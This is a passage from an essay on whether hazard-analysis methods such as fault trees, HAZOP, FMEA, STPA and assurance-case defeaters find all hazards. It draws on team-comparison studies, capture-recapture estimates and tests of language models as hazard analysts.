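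An analyst could have included such a fire in a fault tree, but only after thinking of it. The analyst also has to know which accident to put at the top. Fault trees and selected pairs answer much of the objection about combinations, but people still have to name the accidents and the events that lead to them.

### Leaving branches out of a fault tree

A fault tree can also look complete when it is not. In *Fault Trees* (1978, republished in a 2012 book), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested how well people notice what a tree leaves out, using a tree of reasons why a car might not start.

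College students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start and estimated how many of the delays were due to each branch of a tree of causes. One group saw a tree with six named causes and a seventh branch for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the named causes removed. All three groups were told that the named causes probably didn't cover every possibility.

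If people had noticed the gaps, they would have added the missing causes' share to "all other problems". The table gives the average estimates.

| Branch | Full tree (93 people) | Starting, ignition and mischief removed (29 people) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
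| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| Correct share for "other", judging by the full tree | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

In the second group, the removed causes had accounted for 39 percentage points, but "all other problems" rose by only 6.2. The students therefore moved about 16% of the missing share to that category, and the third group moved about 28%. They gave most of the rest to the causes they could still see.

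Fischhoff and colleagues repeated the test with garage mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. The 13 who saw the full tree assigned 6.0% to "all other problems". The 16 who saw the tree without starting, ignition and mischief assigned 21.5% to that category, when they should have assigned 44.1%. The mechanics therefore moved about 41% of the missing share there, compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree, so Slovic and colleagues are a little harsh in calling them almost as insensitive as the students. But the groups of mechanics were small, and they still overlooked more than half of the missing share.

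A second study gave the same result. In that study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start. If safety reviewers react the same way, leaving hazards off a list could make a system look safer.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, later tested three explanations for why people give "other" too little weight. The missing causes may not come to mind, which psychologists call an availability effect. People may also put a missing cause under a different heading, such as by counting a bad connection between the battery and the starter as a battery problem. Or they may trust the tree's designer to have included everything important.

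Russo and Kolzow found that availability was a broad threat to such estimates and that ambiguous categories made them worse. They found no evidence that trust in the designer contributed. The original finding therefore holds up, but part of the misplaced share may come from people sorting causes differently rather than forgetting them.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about hazard searches. Fischhoff and colleagues asked individuals to estimate how common various causes were, not to look for new ones, whereas members of a HAZOP team can correct one another. Everyone in the main comparison had a tree, so the results don't show that having a list is worse than having none. They also give some support to long checklists. The students who saw the full tree attributed 39% of cases to three causes that the second group largely overlooked, because those causes were on the page.

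### Prompts as a start

Defenders of HAZOP reply that guidewords are supposed to start a team's thinking. BSI calls deviations "triggering devices", which fits this view. A team is using the method badly if someone reads out "reverse flow", hears no immediate answer and moves on to the next cell.

The car experiment is a good reason to heed the warning against mechanical use. The students had read that their list was probably incomplete, but this didn't help them much, and a similar note on a worksheet may not help a tired team either. A leader might do better to have people write down their own worries before they see the prompts, and to leave time at the end for hazards the prompts don't cover.

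This is a fair defence of guidewords, but it weakens the claim that they make a search complete, because the hazards then come from the discussion and not from the grid. If the chosen parameters cover everything that matters, the intended behaviour is itself safe, and the team recognises each danger when the matching prompt comes up, a full grid will still find every hazard that a single deviation can cause. Filling in more cells doesn't establish any of these demanding conditions.

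### Counter-cases

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 relies more on people challenging the argument. In *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (2017), Rushby says that the main objection to assurance cases is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that supports existing beliefs. Rushby proposes having several reviewers with different points of view attack the argument by asking "what if this happens" or "what if that is not true". Rushby doesn't find the division into rebutting, undercutting and undermining defeaters very helpful, but still wants software tools to provide systematic ways of proposing defeaters.

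Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, go further and suggest a counter-case, a full argument that the system is *not* safe, which a separate team could write. The developers of an insulin pump have to deal with every serious way it could hurt a patient, but whoever writes the counter-case needs to find only one that the developers missed. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to the imbalance between attackers and defenders in computer security.

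They also warn that a completely independent team might structure its argument so differently that its objections have little to do with the original case. They suggest that the opponents could start by inverting the original case, turning doubts the developers have dealt with into claims and the developers' claims into sources of doubt.

Turning the developers' safety case around should keep the opponents' objections relevant, but it also gives them the developers' list. For Hawkins's insulin pump, they would start with blood sugar and infection, and may still not think of an allergy. Starting afresh would give them a better chance of finding it, but would also produce more irrelevant objections.

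In 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby said they would evaluate counter-cases as people began to use the approach. Their 2024 paper, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, still says the best ways to raise and manage defeaters need further evaluation.

### Indefeasibility

All this opposition is meant to serve the standard of "indefeasibility", a term from the philosophy of knowledge. A justification is indefeasible if no new information would overturn it. Rushby introduces the problem behind the standard with an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and believes that it is two. She is right and has a reason for her belief, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier, and she would no longer trust that reason if she learned this.

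For a safety case, this means that people have looked for doubts thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the "stopping condition" for developing and assessing a case. A team that has finished its list still can't stop while someone has a serious unanswered doubt.

Small doubts may remain if people have identified them and judged the risk low enough. Minor ones can still add up, so developers also have to control their number: "10 might be OK, but not 100." Developers cannot judge the risk of doubts that nobody has raised, or control how many there are.

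The exact wording of the standard matters. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2020 that a case loses its indefeasibility when there may be doubts nobody knows about. Taken literally, this rules out every real system. Rushby's 2017 version is more realistic and requires only that people can't imagine new evidence that would change their belief, but a team with little imagination could easily meet that requirement. The 2024 version requires people to be confident that they have overlooked nothing important, so the result depends on how far their confidence can be trusted.

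Experts are often too confident. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before the clay under it gave way. Each also gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the seven ranges did. Slovic and colleagues also cite a congressional committee that blamed the 1976 collapse of the Teton Dam on the engineers' unwarranted certainty that they had solved the serious problems that arose during construction.

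### Checking for indefeasibility without a list

Reviewers therefore need more than the developers' confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby want an argument over hazards to include a separate claim that the developers have identified all the hazards and considered them "both individually and in combination". This adds the premise missing from the argument about hazards A and B and answers the objection about pairs. To support this claim, they suggest evidence that the developers diligently used a well-accepted method of hazard analysis, and Rushby adds the method's past record.

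The evidence would probably come from a method such as HAZOP, FMEA or STPA. Developers can still use prompt lists under the standard, but they have to argue that their lists were good enough.

Bloomfield and Rushby also bring lists into Assurance 2.0 by recommending reusable "theories" for common parts of a safety case. Their 2020 example concerns testing, which can mislead if the method for judging results is wrong, the procedure is faulty, or somebody tested a different version of the software. A good theory of testing would list all such threats, and experts could review it once for use in many safety cases. This is probably better than having each team start again, but the experts still have to argue that the list is complete.

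Bloomfield and Rushby aren't sure they have found every source of doubt, so they add a box labelled "other doubts". Adding the box is honest, but the students in the fault tree experiment gave a similar branch far too little weight.

One partial check needs no list of hazards, because a hazard that nobody listed can still cause trouble once people use the system. Suppose developers have a probability *p* that an aircraft has no dangerous fault, counting a missed hazard as a fault. If there is a fault, it causes an accident on a given flight with probability *q*. After *r* flights without an accident, the probability that there is no fault rises to

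*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)^*r*).

Suppose there is a 90% chance that an aircraft has no fault that the search missed, and that such a fault would cause an accident once in 1,000 flights. A thousand safe flights raise that chance to about 96%. If the fault would cause an accident only once in a million flights, the same thousand flights leave it at about 90%. Early use can reveal the more frequent dangers that a search missed, but it gives very little evidence about the rare ones.

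Rushby thinks this kind of reasoning helps explain aviation's success. Airlines begin with a small number of new aircraft, and each period of safe flying supports the next, larger one. Regulators order corrections when incidents reveal faults. The reasoning still depends on the initial 90% confidence, which testing can't easily supply. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that without any prior confidence in a system, showing that it fails less than once in a billion hours would take about 115,000 years of testing.

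Rushby also considers indefeasibility credible only if both the system and its surroundings are predictable. Traditional aircraft controls meet these conditions because they have well-understood physics, simple devices and trained pilots, but Rushby thinks the conditions are becoming harder to meet in modern systems.

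## How many hazards structured methods find and miss

Supporters of a full grid expect a team that works through every prompt to find nearly every hazard, while sceptics expect it to miss some that matter. Counting the hazards a team finds cannot settle this, because nobody knows how many a real system has.

### Substitutes for a full list

Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, sensibly held that an analyst should know which types of hazard the search has found and which remain uninvestigated. A team can't learn this from its own worksheet. Wu and Lind (2017), in *Combining empirical knowledge and first principles qualitative and quantitative models in HAZOP*, point out that methods based on experience rely on experts to say what counts as a hazard, so they have no systematic way to ensure that the list is complete.

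Researchers therefore compare a team's list with something else.

| Comparison | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Accident and incident records | Whether the team foresaw problems that really happened | Whether it found hazards that haven't yet caused a reported incident |
| A second team | How far the result depends on who takes part | Which hazards both teams missed |
| A second method | Whether another approach adds hazards | Whether the method or the people made the difference, unless several teams use each method |
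| Seeded problems | What share of planted faults the team finds | Whether real faults are as easy to find as planted ones |

Incident records are the most direct evidence of how many real hazards a method finds, because they start from things that happened. If two teams study the same system and produce different lists, at least one list must be incomplete, provided all the entries are genuine. Matching lists don't show that either is complete, because both teams may have missed the same hazards.

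Seeding faults at least provides a known total. Suppose someone plants 20 faults in a set of drawings and the team finds 15 of them, along with 45 genuine faults. If the team is equally good at finding both kinds, it has found 75% of the genuine faults, which number about 60. But people can plant only the faults they can imagine, and a review team can probably imagine those too. Instead of seeding faults, the hospital studies described next compared their lists with those from other teams and methods, and with incident reports.

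### Two teams with the same method

Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, had two teams analyse in parallel the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can damage the kidneys or hearing if the dose is wrong. Each team had seven members from the same English hospital trust and met four times, for 90 minutes each time. Shebl gave both teams the same start and end points, and they drew flowcharts of the steps in between before looking for failures.

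The teams' flowcharts were similar, and each team listed 50 potential failures, but only 17 failures appeared on both lists. Together the teams found about 83 different failures. If all of these are genuine, each team found at most about 60% of the failures that exist, and less if there were others that both teams missed.

Some of the differences reflect who was on each team. One team included a laboratory manager and gave laboratory analysis its own step. The other had four pharmacists and put a pharmacy review into its flowchart twice. Much the same dependence on team membership had led ICI to develop HAZOP.

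The teams also disagreed about which failures mattered. In this version of FMEA, a team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores. Giving the drug to the wrong patient scored 12 from one team and 168 from the other. The teams' lists of the five most serious failures had no failures in common. This disagreement affects safety, even though it isn't a failure to find hazards, because a hospital with limited time may act only on the highest scores.

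Multiplying the ratings adds another problem. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) explain in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* that the ratings only put failures in order, so a severity of 8 isn't twice as bad as a severity of 4. Two failures can both score 192, one as 3 × 8 × 8 and the other as 8 × 3 × 8, where the first number is severity. If the team raises each severity by one point, the first score rises by 64 and the second by only 24.

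### Comparing the lists with incident reports

Shebl and colleagues also compared the two teams' lists with incidents that hospital staff had reported between January 2006 and January 2009. Of the 52 reports about the two antibiotics, 22 fell within the scope of the analysis. The teams had listed the type of failure involved in 13 of these, or 59%. Of the other nine, seven were about omitted doses and two were about prescriptions with the wrong route of administration.

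Omitted doses were the most commonly reported failure, but neither team listed them. A fixed prompt would probably have helped. Applying the HAZOP guideword "no" to "give the dose" immediately suggests an omitted dose, as does the entry "fails to operate when it should" in the US Department of Defense's list for FMEA. Listing omitted doses would have raised the result from 13 to 20 out of 22.

The 59% also depends on how strictly the researchers matched incidents to failures. With looser matching, several of the nine misses might have counted as hits. Both teams had listed the drug being out of stock and the patient having no IV line, either of which can lead to an omitted dose. One team had listed giving the drug by the wrong route, but not prescribing it by the wrong route.

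The researchers also asked 56 hospital staff who hadn't joined the teams to look for gaps. Only three replied, all senior doctors. One thought the second team's analysis was very comprehensive and couldn't think of anything to add. Another, who reviewed the first team's analysis, found several omissions. For instance, staff might not check whether a patient was really allergic to penicillin, so vancomycin might not be the best choice. They might also measure the drug in a patient's blood without recording when they took the sample and when they gave the dose, which the doctor called the most common failing. The second team had included unrecorded sample times among its five most serious problems, but the first team had missed them.

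Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, made a similar comparison for lung radiotherapy at a British cancer centre. Their team of seven agreed on a list of 36 ways the treatment process could fail. Staff had reported 38 incidents over two years, during which the centre treated 750 patients, and the list covered 25 of those incidents (66%). Of the 13 it did not cover, six were delays, three were problems with appointment times, two were missed scans, one was a communication error and one was a software fault that the manufacturer considered unpredictable.

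A team worried about radiation doses could easily overlook a late appointment. The researchers added four failures to the list after seeing the reports.

They had also kept their entries broad, for example by counting an unusable treatment plan as one failure though it could arise in many ways. According to Gilmore and Rowbottom, published FMEAs of another type of radiotherapy list from 86 to 409 failures. The length of a list is therefore a poor measure of its coverage, since a team can lengthen it by splitting entries. Broad entries also make it easier to match an incident to something on the list.

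These two comparisons are evidence about real coverage, and they suggest that hospital teams foresee around three-fifths to two-thirds of the everyday problems that staff report. That estimate comes from only 60 incidents, and the analysts worked in the services concerned, so they may have remembered some of those incidents.

The comparisons provide much less evidence about serious accidents. The worst of the radiotherapy incidents were minor, and the antibiotic incidents that matched the teams' lists had caused little or no harm. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues write in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations* that even fifteen or so years of satisfactory operation on an oil or gas platform wouldn't be enough to rule out an unacceptable weakness in a safety system.

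Incident reports are still useful for updating an analysis. At another radiotherapy department, all six adverse events and 31 of the 32 near misses that staff reported were relevant to the department's FMEA, according to *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*. Most of the serious reports could therefore help to improve the list, though the FMEA had not necessarily predicted the events they described.

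### Two methods in one clinic

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, compared two methods at a London service for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The methods were a version of FMEA adapted for healthcare and the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), a quicker method in which a facilitator prompts a group with guidewords and "what if" questions.

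Each method had its own group of three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. The same facilitators ran both sessions on the same day, using the same diagram of the clinic's work. The SWIFT group found 61 risks in two hours, while the FMEA group found 72 in six hours.

| | SWIFT | FMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Risks found | 61 | 72 |
| Also found by the other method | 17 | 16 |
| Partly found by the other method | 11 | 14 |
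| Not found by the other method | 33 | 42 |

The counts in each row differ because one group sometimes split a risk that the other group treated as a single item. Matching the risks was difficult, and two researchers who judged the matches independently agreed only moderately at first. They settled their disagreements by discussion.

The FMEA group gave 12 risks its highest rating and wanted to pursue them. SWIFT fully matched none of these and partly matched five. The seven it missed included recording the wrong dose and failing to make sure that a patient understands a new dose.

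The FMEA group had three times as long as the other group and was made up of different people, so Potts and colleagues' results don't show which method covers more of the real risks. They do show that at least one of the lists was incomplete, because each method found only about a third of the risks that the other found, if partial matches count as half. Shebl's two teams, who used the same method, shared 34% of the failures they identified. The settings differ too much for a firm comparison, but changing the method as well as the people doesn't seem to have made the lists much less alike.

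The service's incident investigations, staff interviews and management board records had already identified communication with family doctors and other services as a central problem, but both groups largely missed it. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the clinic takes blood samples. Both said little about choosing and checking the machine that measures blood clotting, and neither mentioned that a patient's own paper record might disagree with the clinic's electronic one.

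Potts and colleagues blame the diagram for much of this. It covered only work under the service's direct control and described that work as a series of steps, so it left out the hand-over to other services and the condition of the equipment. The FMEA group raised patients' understanding as a general concern but put it aside because it didn't fit the method's structure.

This illustrates the gap between model coverage and real coverage. Both groups could have applied every prompt to every step on the diagram and still not considered the handover of a patient from one service to another.

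### Estimating what both teams missed

Potts and colleagues also estimated how many risks neither group had found. They used capture-recapture, a technique ecologists use to estimate the size of animal populations. An ecologist catches some of the fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. The share of marked fish in a second catch indicates what fraction of the lake's fish were in the first.

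The same reasoning works for lists of hazards. Suppose team A finds 40 hazards and team B finds 30, with 20 on both lists. Team B has found 20 of team A's 40, which is half. If team B is equally good at finding the hazards that team A missed, its 30 hazards are half of the total, so there must be 60. The general formula is

*N* = *a* × *b* / *m* = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60,

where *a* and *b* are the numbers each team found, *m* is the number they have in common, and *N* is the estimated total. Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 hazards, so an estimated 10 remain unfound.

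Potts and colleagues used the Chapman method, a variant that works better for small numbers:

*N* = (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1.

They counted partial matches as half, which makes the overlap about 22.75 on average. This gives

*N* = 73 × 62 / 23.75 − 1 ≈ 190.

The two groups had found about 110 different risks, so the estimate implies that they missed about 80. FMEA had found 38% of the estimated total and SWIFT 32%. The same calculation for Shebl's antibiotic teams gives a total of about 144 failures, of which the teams had found 83.

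These figures are less exact than they look, because they depend on the researchers' judgement of which entries mean the same thing. With the same results from both groups, the estimate would have been about 258 if Potts and colleagues had ignored partial matches, and about 150 if they had counted them in full.

### Why shared guidewords make the estimate too low

Capture-recapture assumes that the teams search independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Teams that use the same guidewords break both assumptions. "Reverse flow" points both teams to the siphon in the refuelling hose, while neither team gets help finding a hazard that no guideword suggests. The teams' findings therefore overlap more, which lowers the estimate of the total number of hazards.

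In the extreme case, the prompts don't lead either team to some of the hazards. Suppose the guidewords can lead a team to the 60 hazards in the first example but not to 40 others. Team A finds 40 of the 60, team B finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. Neither team finds any of the other 40, so the formula still gives 60 when there are 100 hazards. It would also give 60 if there were 400 others instead of 40.

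Less extreme differences have a similar effect. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, and the guidewords make 20 of them easy to find. Each team has a 90% chance of finding each of those 20 and a 20% chance of finding each of the other 80.

| | Hazards | Found by each team, on average | Found by both, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 18 | 16.2 |
| Hard | 80 | 16 | 3.2 |
| All | 100 | 34 | 19.4 |

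The formula gives 34 × 34 / 19.4, or about 60 hazards. The teams have found about 49 between them, so they would expect 11 more to remain, when 51 actually do. Most of the overlap comes from the easy hazards, which makes each team look better at finding the hard ones than it is.

The estimate can also be too high. A team of pharmacists and a team of laboratory staff may each find hazards the other tends to miss, which reduces the overlap between their lists and raises the estimate. This may have happened with Shebl's teams, given their different members. The estimate also rises if a researcher fails to notice that two differently worded entries describe the same hazard. But when two similar teams use the same drawings and guidewords, the estimate is more likely to be too low, so it is safer to treat it as a minimum.

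A comparison of two HAZOP teams illustrates the danger. According to the Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that audits HAZOPs, each team missed only 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other found. If each had found 100 scenarios, with 95 in common, they would have found 105 between them. Capture-recapture would estimate a total of just over 105, which implies that the teams had missed almost none.

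The consultancy itself gives a reason to doubt this reassuring result. It says HAZOP teams miss accident scenarios mainly because they don't analyse start-up, shutdown and other times when a plant isn't running continuously, and that it finds this gap in more than 80% of the thousands of HAZOPs it has audited. Two teams that both skipped start-up could agree on 95% of their scenarios and still miss the same accident. The consultancy thinks closing this gap should come before worrying about differences between teams, which seems right based on its own figures.

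### What studies of HAZOP have measured

There is less evidence of this kind about HAZOP's coverage than one might expect, given its long use. In the 1990s, Rushton and colleagues asked ten offshore operators how they ran their studies, but not how many hazards the studies found. Most had altered the industry's guidelines to suit themselves. Only a minority recorded an entry for every guideword, and some recorded only the problems that required action. Without fuller records, nobody can check afterwards whether a team judged a deviation harmless or never discussed it.

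The survey also found that companies varied in how they treated start-up, shutdown and maintenance, which supports part of the consultancy's complaint. Rushton and colleagues thought some procedures covered these inadequately.

They accept that HAZOP covers deviations well, but say that a team may still fail to recognise a cause or consequence of a deviation it has discussed, such as the bacteria in the hot-water tank. They also note that a HAZOP often reaches the same scenario by several routes, which gives the team another chance to notice it but can make the meetings so tedious that people stop suggesting anything.

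*Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) avoids the need for a complete list of hazards, which no one has, by counting safeguards instead. The researchers used plant diagrams as the list of safeguards and checked whether the worksheets from 16 HAZOPs of similar oil and gas facilities in Indonesia included them. The safeguards included control systems, alarms that call for an operator to act, automatic safety functions and pressure relief valves.

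The research considered the accuracy of the process information and the operating experience of the facilitator who led each study. Completeness varied significantly with the facilitator's experience and with how consistently the team applied the method. It also tended to improve when teams repeated a study to update it, perhaps because they could start from the earlier worksheet.

The study is useful evidence that the leader matters, as BSI's standard says. But it measures how much of the diagram the teams covered, which is weak evidence of how many hazards they found, because a team could copy every valve into its worksheet and still miss the hazard that the valves can't control. Coverage may still be a good check on carelessness, since a team that overlooks an alarm on the diagram has probably overlooked other things too.

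### Does STPA find more?

Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that HAZOP, fault trees and similar tools rely on assumptions about what causes accidents, and that these assumptions are no longer complete because modern systems depend so much on computers. If so, STPA should find hazards that the older methods miss. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander makes this plausible, but one accident chosen to illustrate an argument can't show how often the older methods miss such hazards.

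None of the team comparisons described above included STPA, so they don't show whether it finds more hazards in practice. A fair test would assign teams to STPA, HAZOP or FMEA and give them all the same system, documents and number of hours. Each method would need several teams, because Shebl's teams differed so much while using the same one. Independent judges who didn't know which method produced each hazard could then compare the lists with later incidents.

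Such a test would also have to deal with hazards that one method wouldn't count. An STPA team might record that a controller gives the wrong command because its information is out of date, while an FMEA team might record a broken sensor that leads to the same accident. A judge would count these as two findings if counting causes, but as one if counting accidents.

### Language models as analysts

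Using a second team takes a lot of staff time. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, quotes an estimate by Franklin, Shebl and Barber that a hospital FMEA takes 96 staff hours, based on eight people attending eight 90-minute meetings. Many hospitals struggle to find the time for one team. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month trial in which staff at a children's hospital service proposed 19 topics and completed eight analyses. Lack of time stopped seven of the others.

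A language model can fill in a worksheet for a few cents, so researchers have begun to test whether it can do some of the analysis. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared worksheets from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama and Gemini with one that experts had prepared. All four models received the same plant diagram and instructions.

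All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. Gemini produced the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, so even at the top of that range only about 13 would be valid. The models also relied too heavily on procedures as safeguards, when a plant may need a valve or an automatic shutdown.

A high similarity score doesn't show that a model has found the hazards. HAZOP worksheets share a vocabulary of pumps, valves, high pressure and low flow, so a model can write one that resembles an expert's while getting the causes wrong.

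Older programs had similar trouble. Pasman and Rogers report in *HAZOP: Our Primary Guide in the Land of Process Risks* that people judged only about 10% to 30% of the scenarios from HAZID, a rule-based program, to be correct and useful. The developers of other programs claimed much better results, but nobody had tested all the programs on the same plants.

Lee and colleagues tested models that are well behind the best available in December 2026, and used only a standard set of instructions. Their figures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

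Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, put more effort into the instructions. They split the analysis of a portable water production system into several stages, gave the model worked examples and prompted it to reason step by step. People who knew the system then reviewed the results for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. Such reviewers can spot an impossible cause fairly easily, but to judge coverage they have to think of the hazards the model missed, which is the same problem the analysis was meant to solve.

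In an earlier study, *Welcome Your New AI Teammate*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024) automated as much as they could of a hazard analysis for self-driving vehicles. They concluded that experts still had to check and correct the results.

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to suggest unsafe commands and how they could arise. Its developers think STPA suits language models because the task is "closed", meaning that the model receives the control structure as input and each request follows a systematic prompt from the STPA handbook. They also hope the model will avoid some of the engineers' confirmation bias.

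A closed task should make it easier to achieve high model coverage, since a language model can work through an entire grid, including every pair of deviations, which a team rarely has time to do. But if the engineers left something out of the control structure, a tool that works only from that structure will probably miss it too. The London clinic's diagram had this problem.

None of these tests compared a language model's list with later accidents, so they don't measure how many of the real hazards a model finds. Where experts wrote the reference worksheet, a model gets no credit for finding a hazard that the experts missed, and may lose marks for it. A better test would compare the lists with recent incidents, since older ones may be in the model's training data.

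A language model could still serve as a cheap second team. If it finds a genuine hazard that the engineers missed, their list was incomplete, even if the model got other things wrong. Agreement between the model and the engineers would be much weaker evidence that the list is complete, because the model has learned from the same textbooks and accident reports and probably finds the same hazards easy to spot. Running one model ten times would make this problem worse. The runs would mostly miss the same hazards, so capture-recapture would suggest that hardly any were left to find.

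## Whether prompts applied to an argument produce new doubts or only sort them

Shebl could check two hospital teams' lists against incident reports. Reviewers of a safety argument seldom have such a record, because few safety cases are public and nobody logs the doubts reviewers should have raised. This makes it harder to tell whether the three types of defeater help people think of new doubts or only help them sort the ones they already had.

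### Where to look and what to look for

Guidewords, failure-mode lists and defeater types leave different amounts of work to the person using them.

| | Guidewords | Failure-mode lists | Defeater types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied to | A property of one part of a design, such as flow | A component or function, such as a valve | A claim, a piece of evidence or a rule in an argument |
| What the prompt suggests | How that property could depart from the intent ("reverse") | How that part could fail ("fails to close") | Which part of the argument to attack ("undercutting") |
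| Where the list comes from | The logic of how an intention can fail, adjusted through practice | Tests and records of similar parts, plus some general conditions | An analysis of what a step in an argument consists of |
| Coverage it can support | Prompt coverage, and model coverage if the team chose the right properties | Prompt coverage, and a check that every part has an entry | Prompt coverage, and a check that every place in the argument has had a look |

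Real coverage is missing from the last row because no list can establish it without some outside comparison.

An insulin pump's safety case might claim that an alarm sounds within two seconds of a blockage, with bench tests as the evidence. An analyst who applies SHARD's guidewords to the alarm gets three possible failures to consider, namely that it never sounds, sounds late or sounds when nothing is blocked. A reviewer using the three defeater types knows to examine the claim, the test results and the inference from the results to the claim, but still has to work out what might be wrong with each.

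However, the defeater types can help a reviewer find doubts that guidewords applied to the alarm would miss, because the problem isn't in the alarm. For example, "undermining" prompts the reviewer to question the tests, which the engineers might have run on last year's software.

In their 2020 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a question that gets a little more out of the types. They recommend "confirmation measures", which compare how well the evidence supports a claim with how well it supports the opposite claim. A simple version is the ratio

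*P*(*E* | *C*) / *P*(*E* | not *C*),

where *E* is the evidence and *C* is the claim. Suppose a working alarm would pass the bench test 99% of the time, but a defective one would pass 90% of the time. The ratio is only 1.1, so the test says little about whether the alarm works. The reviewer then has a reason to ask how a defective alarm could pass. Perhaps the engineers blocked the tube completely, and the defect appears only when the blockage is partial. Bloomfield and Rushby think even an informal estimate can guide the search.

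### A HAZOP of the argument itself

In the late 2000s, Richard Hawkins and Tim Kelly of the University of York tried to combine the two approaches. They treated the safety argument as the design and applied HAZOP guidewords to it. The parts they examined were the six steps of a standard method, devised by Kelly, for building an argument:

1. Identify the goals, which are the claims the argument has to support.
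2. State the basis for those goals, including their scope.
3. Choose a strategy for supporting them.
4. State the basis for the strategy.
5. Work the strategy out into more detailed goals, and repeat the process for each.
6. Identify the evidence for the goals that need no further breakdown.

At each step the guidewords are supposed to reveal assurance deficits, which are gaps in knowledge that limit confidence in the argument. The deviations in this table come from an extract of the results published by Hawkins and Kelly, and the pump examples are illustrative.

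| Deviation | What it might look like for an insulin pump |
|---|---|
| The goal claims more than the evidence can support | The goal is that the pump never gives a wrong dose, but the evidence is 500 hours of testing |
| The goal claims less than the parent claim needs | The goal rules out doses that are too high, but a safe pump must also avoid doses that are too low |
| The goal claims something other than what the developers meant | The goal is about the dose on the display, but they meant the dose that reaches the patient |
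| The scope is undefined | The goal holds "in normal use", and nobody has written down what normal use is |
| The scope is too narrow | The goal covers nurses using the pump in hospital, but patients will take it home |

A reviewer can do more with these than with the word "undercutting", and there is a logical reason why "more" and "less" work well here. Let *N* be the conditions that the parent claim needs the goal to cover, *G* the conditions the goal does cover, and *S* the conditions for which the evidence supports it. The argument holds only if

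*N* ⊆ *G* ⊆ *S*.

A goal must claim enough to support its parent claim, but no more than the evidence can support. Suppose patients will use the pump at temperatures from 5°C to 40°C, but the engineers tested it only from 15°C to 35°C. A goal covering the full range claims more than the tests can support, while a goal covering only the tested range claims less than the parent claim needs. Rewording the goal can't fix this, so the developers will have to do more tests or restrict how people use the pump.

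Both problems would count as undercutting defeaters, so the guidewords split one type of defeater into two questions that a reviewer can answer by comparing lists of conditions. But the reviewer needs the right lists. If nobody realises that patients leave pumps in hot cars, *N* will stop at 40°C and the reviewer will find nothing wrong.

Hawkins and Kelly didn't test whether reviewers find more gaps with the guidewords than without them. The extract shows that the words fit some recognisable weaknesses in arguments, which is much easier to show. Hawkins and Kelly came closer in a later paper with two York colleagues, *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* (Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues, 2011). In two real-world case studies, they assessed, among other things, whether ready-made argument patterns could reveal assurance deficits, but they didn't assess guidewords.

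### Which gaps to leave open

A search like this can turn up more gaps than anyone could close, so Hawkins and Kelly also needed a rule for accepting the ones that remain. They say developers should be "as confident as reasonably practicable". This copies the British test for risk, "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company must reduce a risk unless the cost would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Developers can likewise leave a gap open if closing it would cost far more than the extra confidence is worth.

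To apply the rule, developers need some idea of what the missing evidence might show. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues call assurance deficits "blind spots", where missing evidence could turn out to be good or bad. In their example, developers claim that their software will always return a value, but nobody has analysed the order in which its instructions can run. That analysis might support the claim or reveal an infinite loop. The developers should ask how probable the loop is, because a high probability makes the analysis worth doing and a very low one may justify leaving it out.

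Hawkins and colleagues say that listing the blind spots guides an "otherwise boundless search for counter-evidence". They want a separate confidence argument wherever the safety argument asserts that its reasoning is sufficient, its context is appropriate or its evidence is good enough. The defeater types identify nearly the same places, but leave out context. For the doubts themselves, Hawkins and colleagues too draw on experience, listing six ways that software testing can mislead, such as when testers don't follow the procedure or somebody corrupts the results before the analysis.

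The confidence argument also has to show that developers have identified the remaining gaps as completely as practicable. Developers can't apply the rule for accepting gaps to one that nobody has noticed, such as the allergies missing from Hawkins's insulin pump log.

### Doubts in real eliminative arguments

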